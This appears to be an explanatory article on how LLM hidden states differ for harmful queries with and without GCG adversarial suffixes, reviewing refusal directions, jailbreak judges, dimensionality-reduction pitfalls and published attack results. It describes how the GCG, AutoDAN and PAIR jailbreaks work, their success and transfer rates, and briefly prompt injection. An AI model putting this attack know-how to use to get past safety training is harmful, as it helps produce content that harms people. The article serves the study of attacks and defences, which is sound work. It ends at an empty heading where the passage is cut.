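# How harmful queries with and without adversarial suffixes appear in a language model's hidden space

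## Harmful queries, adversarial suffixes and hidden states

Harmful queries are requests that developers train a chat model to refuse. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that an attacker adds to the end of such a query to make the model comply. Attackers find these suffixes with an automated search. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to break into a secured building, but begin to list steps when the same request is followed by a short run of jumbled words and punctuation.

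Adding an adversarial suffix to a harmful query changes neither the underlying request nor the model's weights. The difference in how the model responds must therefore arise in the vectors it computes between reading the prompt and producing the first word of its reply. Since 2023, researchers have recorded these vectors for harmful queries with and without suffixes, plotted them in two dimensions, and used the plots as clues to why the attack works. Interpreting such a plot requires knowing what each point represents.

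### From prompt to first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 18 and 80 layers and wrote the update for the token at position i roughly like this:

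x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ at the next layer = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only component that brings in information from other positions, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. The vector xᵢ at a given layer is the hidden state of token i at that layer, and each point in the plots is one such vector.

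The attention term at position i covers only positions 1 to i, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because the suffix follows the query, it does not change the hidden states at the query's tokens in any layer. It can affect only the hidden states at its own tokens and later ones.

The prompt continues past the user's message because software wraps the message in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. In the Llama-3 template, five tokens follow the message. Two token positions matter below. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's message, and the last template token is the final one before the reply. When an attacker adds a suffix, the last instruction token becomes the end of the suffix, so comparing the prompts with and without the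 suffix at that position means comparing two different tokens. The last template token is the same in both prompts, which makes it a better place to compare them.

The reply also starts at the last template token. The model converts the final-layer state there into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the first word of the reply from these. Anything in the prompt that affects the first word, including the harmful request and the suffix, must therefore have reached this one vector by the final layer. A middle-layer state may not yet hold all of that information, since later layers can still bring in more from earlier tokens. The final-layer vector also determines only the first word, because the model computes new states for later words, and these can again draw on the whole prompt.

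The first word of a response can indicate whether a model is refusing. Arditi and colleagues observed that each model begins its refusals with one of a few phrases. For the Gemma models, the single token "I" (as in "I cannot") was enough to build a usable measure. They summed the probabilities of such tokens at the last template token and took the log-odds, so a positive value means the model is more likely than not to refuse. In Gemma 2B, this measure separated harmful from harmless queries well without the model having to generate a response.

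### Where the suffixes come from

Most of the suffixes in this literature come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses a model's gradients to swap tokens in the suffix until the reply is likely to begin with an agreeing phrase, in the hope that a model that starts by agreeing will continue to comply.

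Zou and colleagues also built AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful instructions, and used it to test whether a suffix works on queries it was not made for. They optimised one suffix on 25 instructions and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of those with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open-weight models from 2023. But suffixes vary in how well they generalise. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for a single instruction, and tested them on 741 instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. A plot made with one strong suffix may therefore not show how typical suffixes behave. Because any added text also shifts the hidden state somewhat, Arditi and colleagues ran each query a third time with a random suffix of the same length as the adversarial one.

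The 2023 paper became famous because its suffixes transferred to other models. Zou and colleagues copied suffixes made on Vicuna models into commercial chatbots. The better of two suffixes succeeded on 34.3% of queries with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. It never worked on Claude 2. The often-repeated higher figures, 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, include every query on which at least one of several suffixes worked. These figures are all out of date. Zou and colleagues reported on the project's web page that they had warned the companies before publication and expected some of the exact strings to stop working.

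Transfer to newer commercial models looks much weaker, although the best recent test is of a related problem, prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a document that an AI agent will open. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but that strings made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

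Running the GCG search directly on newer open models gives uneven results. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports success on 5% of queries for Llama-3-8B and 77% for Mistral, and attributes the gap to Meta's safety training. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, and concluded that larger models resist better. Their results don't seem sufficient to show this, because the three models come from three developers, so size and safety training vary together. They also kept the search short to save computation, which may well have reduced its success most on the largest model. It is safer to conclude that GCG still works on some recent open models and hardly at all on others. Reading hidden states, like computing gradients, requires access to the weights, so the plots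 can show only open models, and they mostly show small ones on which the attack succeeds.

### When an attack counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked queries that a judge rates as answered harmfully. Plots that colour points as "succeeded" or "failed" use the same verdicts, so both the rate and the colours depend on the judge's accuracy.

The simplest way to judge an attack is to check the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count the attack as a success if none appear. Tan and colleagues used both this method and GPT-4o to score the same attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The phrase list gave a success rate of 93.3%, compared with the 62.6% from GPT-4o reported above. The list was useless on GPT-OSS-20B because that model writes out its reasoning first and rarely uses the stock phrases in it.

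A refusal phrase is not a reliable sign of whether a reply is harmful. Arditi and colleagues give examples from models with edited weights and no adversarial suffix, but the ambiguity is the same with a suffix. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model explained that it is round. Asked for a bomb tutorial, another produced what reads like a recipe for bath salts. Both replies were harmless, though neither contained a refusal phrase. A third model began with a refusal and then outlined the forbidden steps anyway. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attacks other than GCG. Of the attacks carried over to Gemma 3, 44 to 46% met no refusal, but a judge rated only 4.5 to 6.7% as harmful successes.

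Most recent studies therefore use a second language model as the judge. How far to trust one is disputed:

- *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, with human raters on 97 replies and found 94.8% agreement. All five errors ran the same way, with the judge counting a safe reply as a success.
- *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, likewise found that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. Two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.
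- Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a different complaint. Llama Guard often gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant replies, so a low score may mean a refusal or may mean gibberish. They switched to the classifier from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful queries.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) measured the agreement between several judges reply by reply and found it positive but only moderate. Such disagreement can change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites one attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

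Some points in any plot of successes and failures will therefore have the wrong colour, and where the two clouds overlap, part of the overlap may come from labelling errors by the judge. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a classifier that grades each reply from 0 to 1, and they sensibly label scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as borderline instead of forcing a verdict. The best way to label replies also depends on what the plot is meant to show. The flat-Earth reply is a failed attack, but the model did not refuse, so a hidden state that looks like acceptance would be correct for it. For questions about refusal, labels from the crude phrase list can be more suitable.

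### Measuring a state against a direction

A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of coordinates with no predefined meanings. To help interpret this space, researchers run plain harmful and harmless queries through the model. The harmful queries usually come from AdvBench or from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 instructions in ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. The harmless ones usually come from Alpaca, a large collection of everyday instructions (write a speech for Memorial Day, describe two benefits of college).

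The simplest summary of how the two groups differ is the difference of means. For a chosen layer and token position,

r = (mean hidden state of the harmful queries) − (mean hidden state of the harmless queries).

The vector r is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues used 128 queries of each kind to compute a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the message, then kept the candidate that performed best when they removed it from the model or added it. The selected direction came from the last template token for 9 of their 13 models, but for Llama-3 8B it came from the token that closes the user's message, so the refusal direction is not always computed at the same token position.

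The name "refusal direction" is more specific than the formula justifies. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful queries and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups' hidden states combines whatever represents harm with whatever leads to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could equally represent "harm" or "danger". The two sets probably differ in topic and phrasing, and the subtraction also captures those differences.

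Two common measures of how much a hidden state x contains of a direction r are the projection and the cosine similarity. The projection is the dot product x · r divided by the length of r. The cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of x, so it depends on the direction of x but not its length. It ranges from −1 to 1.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows that they can disagree. Let the harmful mean be (5, 2) and the harmless mean (1, −1). Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5, and the projection of any state (a, b) is 0.8a + 0.6b. The harmful mean itself projects to 5.2 and the harmless mean to 0.2. Now take one harmful query alone and with two different suffixes:

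| Hidden state | Coordinates | Length | Projection on r | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | (6, 2) | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| Query with suffix A | (2, −1) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Query with suffix B | (12, −6) | 13.4 | 6.0 | 0.45 |

The two suffixes have the same effect on the cosine, but the projections differ. Suffix A removes most of the refusal component and leaves the state close to the harmless mean, while suffix B leaves that component unchanged and adds an unrelated one. Models of this kind rescale a state before the next layer uses it, which is a reason to prefer the cosine. But a fall in cosine alone does not show whether a suffix erased the refusal component or made it a smaller share of the state by adding something else.

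## How a two-dimensional plot of hidden states is made

Projecting a hidden state onto the refusal direction reduces it to one number. A two-dimensional plot keeps two, and researchers usually compute the directions from the data instead of fixing them in advance. The plot still loses most of the information in the hidden state, and what it loses depends on choices that the finished plot rarely shows.

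### What each point stands for

To make the plot, a researcher first chooses the queries, a token position (usually the last template token) and a layer. The choice of layer affects what a gap between clusters means. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) uses the final layer of several reasoning models, because the last token's vector there directly determines the next token. But if a model begins one reply with "Sure" and another with "I cannot", its final-layer vectors for the two prompts must differ, so separate clusters of answered and refused prompts mostly reflect a difference already visible in the replies. A gap in a middle layer is more informative, since several layers of computation remain before the model chooses a word.

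The points can be the hidden states themselves or differences between them. For query i, the difference is

dᵢ = (state with suffix) − (state without suffix).

Subtracting a query's hidden state without the suffix from its hidden state with the suffix removes much of what is particular to the query, such as its topic, and leaves what the suffix changed. However, the standard plotting method begins by subtracting the mean of all the points, which for these differences is the average effect of the suffixes. The plot then shows only how individual suffixes depart from that average. Showing the average effect itself requires skipping this step or reporting the mean difference separately.

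### Finding the two axes

The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the states onto perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along each. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance or reconstructs the original points with less error.

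For n states x₁, …, xₙ, the calculation starts with the mean and the covariance matrix:

μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

For any vector v of length 1, the number vᵀCv is the variance of the states along v. The first principal component, v₁, is the vector that makes this number as large as possible. The second, v₂, does the same among vectors perpendicular to v₁. They are the eigenvectors of C with the two largest eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, and each eigenvalue equals the variance along its component. The plot then places a state x at

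z = (v₁ · (x − μ), v₂ · (x − μ)).

The vector −v₁ would serve as well as v₁, so it means nothing whether the harmless queries appear on the left or the right.

The explained variance of component k is its share of the total variance, λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He et al., 2024) fitted axes for Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries, and the first two components explained 46.4% and 4.0% of the variance. The plot therefore omits about half of the variation among these queries. The queries spread about 3.4 times as widely along the first axis as along the second (the square root of 46.4/4.0), so a plot that stretches both axes to fill a square exaggerates the vertical gaps.

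### Fitting the axes on anchors or on everything

A PCA plot can include points that were not used to compute its axes. In an anchored fit, researchers compute μ, v₁ and v₂ only from plain harmful and harmless queries, called anchor prompts, and then project the suffixed queries onto these axes. In a joint fit, they compute μ, v₁ and v₂ from all the queries, including the suffixed ones.

An anchored plot can be badly misleading about where a suffixed query lies. Suppose that hidden states had only three coordinates, with the harmful anchors centred on (0, 0, 0) and the harmless ones on (10, 0, 0). Each group scatters a little along the second coordinate and hardly at all along the third, so an anchored fit picks the first two coordinates as its axes. A suffixed query at (5, 0, 12) then appears exactly halfway between the two centres. A reader would probably conclude that the suffix had made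 the query look half harmless. But its distance from the harmful centre is

√(5² + 0² + 12²) = √169 = 13,

and its distance from the harmless centre is also 13. The centres are only 10 apart, so the query is farther from either group than the groups are from each other. The plot leaves out the one coordinate that makes it unusual.

The plot is still right about the acceptance direction, which runs from the harmful centre to the harmless one. The query really is 5 of the 10 units along it. To find out whether the query has also left the region where the anchors lie, one can compute its distance from the plane of the plot:

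distance² = ‖x − μ‖² − ‖z‖²

Here μ is (5, 0, 0), so the distance is 12, compared with almost zero for the anchors. The explained variance doesn't reflect this distance, because in an anchored fit it is calculated only from the anchors. It could be 99% even if the plot missed everything distinctive about the suffixed queries.

A joint fit that includes many suffixed queries would show them as a third cluster. Suppose they make up a share p of all the points, and the rest are half harmful and half harmless. If we ignore the scatter within groups, the variance is 25(1 − p) along the first coordinate and 144p(1 − p) along the third. The third coordinate becomes the first axis of the plot once p exceeds 25/144, or about 17%. With equal numbers of harmful, harmless and suffixed queries, the third coordinate explains about 66% of the variance and the first explains the other 34%. The three groups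 then form a triangle in the plot with sides of 13, 13 and 10, which are the true distances between them.

The disadvantage is that the axes depend on which attacks the fit includes and how many. For example, Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts and fitted PCA jointly for each combination of model and attack method. Their "attacked variants" put an invented conversation full of harmful answers before the prompt and contain no suffixes. In the plots, both benign and harmful prompts seem to drift towards a shared region, and arrows mark the drift. But the researchers drew the arrows by hand, and since each fit has its own axes, readers can't compare arrow directions between panels.

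They also checked the drift without a plot. For each layer of one model, DSQwen2-14B, they trained a linear classifier to tell benign from harmful prompts without the attack, then applied it unchanged to attacked prompts. It still labelled nearly all benign prompts correctly, but in most later layers it labelled almost no harmful prompts as harmful. The attack had moved harmful prompts across the boundary and left benign ones on their own side, which the matching arrows do not show. But the classifier has the same weakness as anchored plots, since it measures attacked prompts along a direction computed from unattacked ones. In the three-coordinate example, a classifier with its boundary at 5 would label a query at (6, 0, 12) harmless, even though it is far from the harmless anchors.

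### What t-SNE and UMAP do to distances

A PCA plot can show two points closer together than they are in the full space, but never farther apart as long as both axes have the same scale. Two popular nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, don't guarantee this.

For each point i, t-SNE first converts distances into the probability that another point j is its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summing over all k other than i

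It chooses σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The method then adjusts the points' positions on the page until the neighbour probabilities computed from those positions match the original ones as closely as possible.

Because σᵢ is large where points are sparse and small where they are dense, the plot evens out differences in density. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed this on artificial data in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, where two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. In a test with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another. The plot showed these distances correctly at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. When each cluster had 200 points instead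 of 50, no perplexity they tried worked. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise appeared to form clusters.

Better settings do not fully solve the problem. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same t-SNE plot can come from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no clusters. If one adds a constant c to every squared distance, the numerator and every term in the denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula gain the same factor, exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 100 between them, so that points are ten times as far from the other cluster as from their own. Adding 10,000 to each squared distance turns the distances into about 100.0 and 100.5. The clusters almost disappear, but the plot stays the same. A wide gap between harmful and harmless queries in a t-SNE plot is therefore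 a poor measure of how different their hidden states are.

How a method treats outliers matters even more for suffixed queries. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others, however far away it was in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. A few suffixed queries at (5, 0, 12) could likewise end up beside the harmless cluster, where a reader would wrongly conclude that the suffixes had disguised them. But PCA's sensitivity to outliers can also hide structure. In another of their tests, a large number of outliers dominated the PCA axes and obscured the two clusters in the rest of the data.

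UMAP also tries to keep neighbours together, and Bergam and colleagues found that it failed in similar ways, although adding a single badly placed point did less damage. *Ptolemy* (2026), a system that arranges data analyses on a UMAP map, treats nearby points as similar and distant points as unrelated, but does not treat twice the distance as twice the difference. Even nearness is not fully reliable. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any method restricted to a fixed, small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbours for almost all inputs, and *DRtool* (2025) warns that t-SNE and UMAP often show clusters in data that have none.

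*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of published work, found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them. De Bodt and colleagues, who include one of UMAP's inventors, argue that the plots are still valuable for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. This seems a fair standard for work on suffixes. A t-SNE or UMAP plot may reveal an unexpected cluster, but it is a poor way to show how far, or in which direction, a suffix moved a query. Zhou and colleagues chose PCA over t-SNE for that reason.

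The choice between anchored and joint fits also affects nonlinear methods, sometimes drastically, as an older study of image classifiers shows. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, made small changes to 9,276 photographs from ten classes to make a neural network misclassify them. They plotted the vectors from the network's second-to-last layer, which have 512 coordinates. To score a plot, they counted how often an altered image's nearest unaltered neighbour belonged to the class that the network had chosen for the altered image. These are the scores for an attack that fooled the network on 99.5% of the images:

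| Method | Fitted on all images | Fitted on unaltered images only |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.406 | 0.377 |
| UMAP | 0.995 | 0.138 |
| Parametric UMAP | 0.990 | 0.977 |

Ordinary UMAP was nearly useless for altered images unless they were included in the fit. Parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to map vectors to positions, placed new points well. Standard t-SNE cannot place new points, so Steinberg and Munro could test it only with a joint fit.

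PCA scored poorly either way, but this is a weak argument against using it for harmful and harmless queries. Two straight axes are unlikely to separate ten classes, but for these queries they need to separate only two groups. The scoring method also assumes that an altered image belongs among images of the class the network assigned to it, so a plot that correctly placed altered images in a region of their own could score badly. Something like this may have happened with a subtler attack, which received the lowest scores. In a parametric UMAP plot, some aeroplane images altered by this attack fell in a region with few unaltered images.

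### Axes that use the labels

PCA, t-SNE and ordinary UMAP ignore which queries are harmful. Researchers add the colours afterwards, so if the groups separate, the labels did not cause it. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to choose the axis. For two groups with means m₁ and m₂, it finds the direction w that maximises

(w · (m₁ − m₂))² / (wᵀSw),

where S is the covariance within the groups. The solution is proportional to S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). This is the difference of means behind the refusal direction, adjusted to give less weight to directions in which each group varies widely. Two groups yield only one such axis.

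LDA chooses the axis that best separates the groups, so it tends to show a gap even when the groups differ little overall. With thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred queries, some direction almost always separates the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. An LDA plot is therefore convincing only for queries that were not used to choose the axis.

*Microsaccade Inspired Probing* (Melo, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2025) plots the same Llama-3.1-8B data with PCA and with LDA. The researchers ran each prompt twice, the second time with a disturbance to the signal that encodes token positions. Each point represents how much the disturbance changed each attention head's pattern and the next-token probabilities, rather than a hidden state. In the PCA plot, attacked and normal prompts formed distinct clusters, most clearly for GCG. LDA separated them more sharply, but the PCA plot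 is better evidence because LDA is designed to separate the groups.

Their results also show that a PCA plot can miss real differences. PCA showed hardly any separation between toxic and non-toxic text, yet a classifier trained on the same measurements was right 82% of the time on one dataset and 80% on another. It is also unclear what the GCG clusters reflect. GCG prompts contain a run of jumbled tokens that ordinary prompts lack, and this alone might change how attention responds to a disturbance, whether or not the model complies.

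### Separation that has nothing to do with harm

PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, whatever causes the variation. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could identify, from 1960, shows shell measurements of 48 turtles. Females of that species are larger than males, so an axis that follows size partly sorts the turtles by sex. Similarly, if the harmful queries in a plot are longer than the harmless ones, an axis that follows length will appear to sort the queries by harm.

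Format can mislead in the same way. If the harmful queries are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, the clusters may reflect grammar rather than harmfulness. Lin and colleagues point out that harmfulness will be a major source of variation when the two sets of anchors differ greatly in harm but are otherwise similar, for example in format and length. But matching the anchors does not remove the problem for suffixed queries, because the suffix makes them longer and usually ends them in gibberish.

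A few very large coordinates can have a similar effect. Language models often have some coordinates far larger than the rest, and PCA picks its axes by absolute variance. Suppose one coordinate is 1,050 for prompts in one format and 950 for prompts in another, while a different coordinate is 0 or 10 depending on whether the prompt is harmful. With equal numbers in each group, the variances are 2,500 and 25. The first axis therefore separates the prompts by format, even though format moves its coordinate only 5% above or below the average.

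Rescaling every hidden state to the same length doesn't solve this, because the large coordinate still dominates the rescaled state. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all coordinates equal variance, but it also amplifies those that contain mostly noise. The researcher can check for the problem by looking at the entries of v₁. If one or two coordinates account for nearly all of it, the researcher can remove them, redraw the plot and see whether the clusters remain.

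### The comparisons a fair plot needs

To separate the effect of an attack from the effects of length and gibberish, a plot needs six groups of points:

| | No suffix | Random suffix | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful query** | The request the model normally refuses | The effect of adding any text of this length | The attack |
| **Harmless query** | The request the model normally answers | The same added text without a harmful request | The optimised string without a harmful request |

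The mean hidden states in the top row, from left to right, are h₀, hᵣ and hₐ, and those in the bottom row are b₀, bᵣ and bₐ. Many plots emphasize the difference hₐ − h₀, which combines the effect of the attack with the other effects of adding text. The difference hₐ − hᵣ removes the effects that a random suffix would also produce.

In the three-coordinate example, the harmful query moved from (0, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 12). If a random suffix moves it to (0, 0, 11), nearly all of the movement away from the anchors comes from adding text, and optimising the suffix mainly adds the 5 units towards the harmless centre. If a random suffix moves it only to (0, 0, 1), the third cluster is specific to the attack and needs its own explanation. The anchored plot would look the same in both cases.

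Shuffling the adversarial suffix's own tokens is a stricter control than using a random suffix of equal length, because it keeps the same tokens and changes only their order. It also helps to mark which adversarial suffixes succeeded, since the failed ones were also optimised but did not make the model comply.

Arditi and colleagues' three runs per query, described earlier, fill the top row of the table. The bottom row makes it possible to compute

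(hₐ − hᵣ) − (bₐ − bᵣ),

which is how much more, or how differently, optimisation moves harmful queries than harmless ones. A result near zero would mean that the suffix pushes both kinds of query in the same way. The attack could still work in that case, since the same push might carry a harmful query past the point where the model stops refusing and make no difference to a query that it was going to answer anyway. A large result would mean that the suffix's effect depends on the request it follows.

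## What the plots show about where suffixed queries fall

Lin and colleagues published distances along with their plots, so readers don't have to judge by eye where the points fall. Their main analysis covers four open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They fitted the axes using only the anchor prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. They took each hidden state from the final layer at the last token of the input. The harmful and harmless anchors have similar wording. For example, one harmless question is about how to capture precious moments with a camera, and its harmful counterpart is about how to capture a person against their will.

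They then projected the first 100 AdvBench queries onto these axes, both unaltered and after each of three attacks: GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves a fluent prompt through random changes and selection; and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. They scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier. An attack counted as failed if the model refused or answered something unrelated to the request.

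### How well the anchors separate

On Llama-2-7B, the first two components capture 50.43% of the variance, and 85.57% of that lies between the two groups of anchors rather than within them. The difference between the groups therefore accounts for at least 43% of all the variance in the hidden states. On Gemma-7B it accounts for only 8%, and the groups separate much less clearly in the plot.

Lin and colleagues conclude that Gemma-7B cannot distinguish harmful from harmless queries, and attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training. Their conclusion seems too strong. In their own tests, Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to only 4.8% of AdvBench queries without an attack, so the model probably does distinguish them from ordinary requests. The model's choice of the first word of its answer can depend on a direction along which the hidden states vary little, and PCA tends to miss such directions.

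### Halfway to the harmless queries

For each group of queries, the paper gives the distance from the group's mean to the centre of the harmful anchors and to the centre of the harmless ones, both measured along the acceptance direction. These distances can be turned into a position that runs from 0% at the harmful centre to 100% at the harmless centre:

position = (distance from the harmful centre) / (distance between the two centres)

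Successful GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B, for example, lie 45.0 units from the harmful centre and 45.5 from the harmless one, so their position is 45.0/90.5, or about 50%. The same calculation gives these averages, with the number of successful attacks out of 100 in brackets:

| Model | No attack | GCG, failed | GCG, succeeded | PAIR, failed | PAIR, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 20% | 50% (40) | 59% | 68% (6) |
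| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 17% | 53% (18) | 55% | 59% (6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 45% | 48% (60) | 61% | 64% (12) |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 49% | 52% (60) | 57% | 55% (36) |

The results for the two Llama 2 models fit the usual reading of such plots, in which successful suffixes make a harmful query look more like a harmless one. Successful suffixes moved queries much farther towards the harmless anchors than failed ones did, but not into the harmless cluster. On all four models, successful GCG attacks ended up on average about halfway between the harmful and harmless centres. That average could mean that most of these queries lie near the midpoint or that some lie near each centre, and the distances alone don't show which. They also don't measure movement away from the plane of the anchors.

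On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, a query's position hardly distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. GCG moved Gemma's queries about 40 percentage points towards the harmless centre, but the failed attacks moved almost as far as the successful ones. Lin and colleagues did not test random suffixes, so any added text may cause some of this movement.

The starting positions also need careful interpretation, because unaltered AdvBench queries already lie at 28% on Llama-3-8B, even though the model gave harmful answers to only 1.35% of them. Their wording may explain this, since AdvBench consists of commands, while the paper's sample anchors are all questions that begin with "How to".

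The distances for Vicuna-7B, which the paper gives only in an appendix, contradict the usual reading. The model's unaltered queries lie at 58%, past the midpoint towards the harmless centre, yet it gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of them. GCG succeeded on 99 of the 100 queries and moved the successful ones back to 8%, close to the harmful centre. The two centres are only 34 units apart on Vicuna-7B, compared with 90 on Llama-2-7B, which has the same architecture. The acceptance direction may therefore capture little about harm in Vicuna-7B. Even so, a suffix can evidently succeed without moving a query towards the harmless anchors.

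### Failed attacks that move farther than successful ones

Comparing different kinds of attack gives another reason to doubt that a query's position determines whether an attack succeeds. On all four models, failed PAIR attacks lie farther towards the harmless centre than successful GCG attacks (59% against 50% on Llama-2-7B, and 61% against 48% on Llama-3-8B). If a model complied with every query past a certain point in this direction, and the successful GCG attacks had passed that point, many of the failed PAIR attacks should have succeeded too.

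A likely explanation is that PAIR rewrites the request, while GCG keeps the original words and adds a suffix. A rewrite may soften a request so much that the model gives a harmless answer. The judge would then record a failed attack even though the model did not refuse, and the hidden state would probably be close to those of harmless queries. Because the paper groups refusals with unrelated answers, it does not show how many PAIR attacks failed this way.

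These are final-layer states, so a position near the harmless anchors may also indicate little more than an ordinary start to the reply, whether or not the rest is harmful.

### Which queries succeed, and when the search stops

Even within GCG, the failed and successful groups contain different queries, and some queries may be easier to attack because they start closer to the harmless anchors. If the 40 queries on which GCG succeeded on Llama-2-7B started at 12% on average, and the other 60 at 2%, the overall starting average would still be 6%. But 10 of the 30 points that separate the two groups would have been there before anyone added a suffix. Lin and colleagues report only the overall starting average, so the size of this effect is unknown.

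The two groups also differ in when the search ended. It stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, while failed attacks used up all the allowed steps. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test without stopping early, which gives these average positions for GCG:

| Model | Stopping at first success: failed, succeeded | Full search: failed, succeeded | Successes in full search |
|---|---|---|---|
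| Llama-2-7B | 20%, 50% | 24%, 39% | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B | 17%, 53% | 19%, 29% | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45%, 48% | 43%, 48% | 10 |
| Gemma-7B | 49%, 52% | 51%, 50% | 49 |

They say that their conclusion still holds. It does for the three Llama models, but the gap between failed and successful attacks shrank from 30 points to 15 on Llama-2-7B and from 36 to 10 on Llama-2-13B. On Gemma-7B the gap reversed slightly. The average position of all 100 attacked queries changed by about 3 points or less on each model, so the suffixes moved queries about as far as before, but on the Llama 2 models the distance had become a poorer guide to which attacks would succeed.

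With the full search, the average position of successful queries fell to 39% and 29% of the way to the harmless anchors on the Llama 2 models. On Llama-2-13B, 18 attacks succeeded with both the early-stopping and the full search, but the full search moved their queries only a little over half as far. These results also count against the simple explanation that successful queries end up halfway because GCG stops once they cross a boundary near the midpoint, where the model starts to comply. If that were the reason, the full search should have carried them well past the midpoint.

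Searching for longer also made many attacks fail. On Llama-3-8B, the number of successes fell from 60 to 10. Lin and colleagues warn that too much optimisation can change what a prompt asks for. In their example, a request for ways to hurt people, with a suffix added, produced advice on estimation skills. The model did not refuse, but the attack counted as a failure. Replies like this may be one reason failed and successful attacks lie so close together on Llama-3-8B.

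The researchers also tested their idea by changing the search to push prompts along the acceptance direction. GCG then succeeded more often on most models. This is better evidence than the plots that moving prompts in this direction can contribute to success.

They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase prompts from this test on Llama-2-7B, and most of the attacks stopped working. For attacks that had succeeded and now failed, the shift caused by paraphrasing accounted for 54% of the variance in the first two components, but only 12% in the others. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a change in harmfulness that leaves the rest of the meaning mostly intact. However, the search was designed to push these prompts along a direction within the first two components, so reversing that shift would affect those components most in any case.

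### Comparing each query with itself

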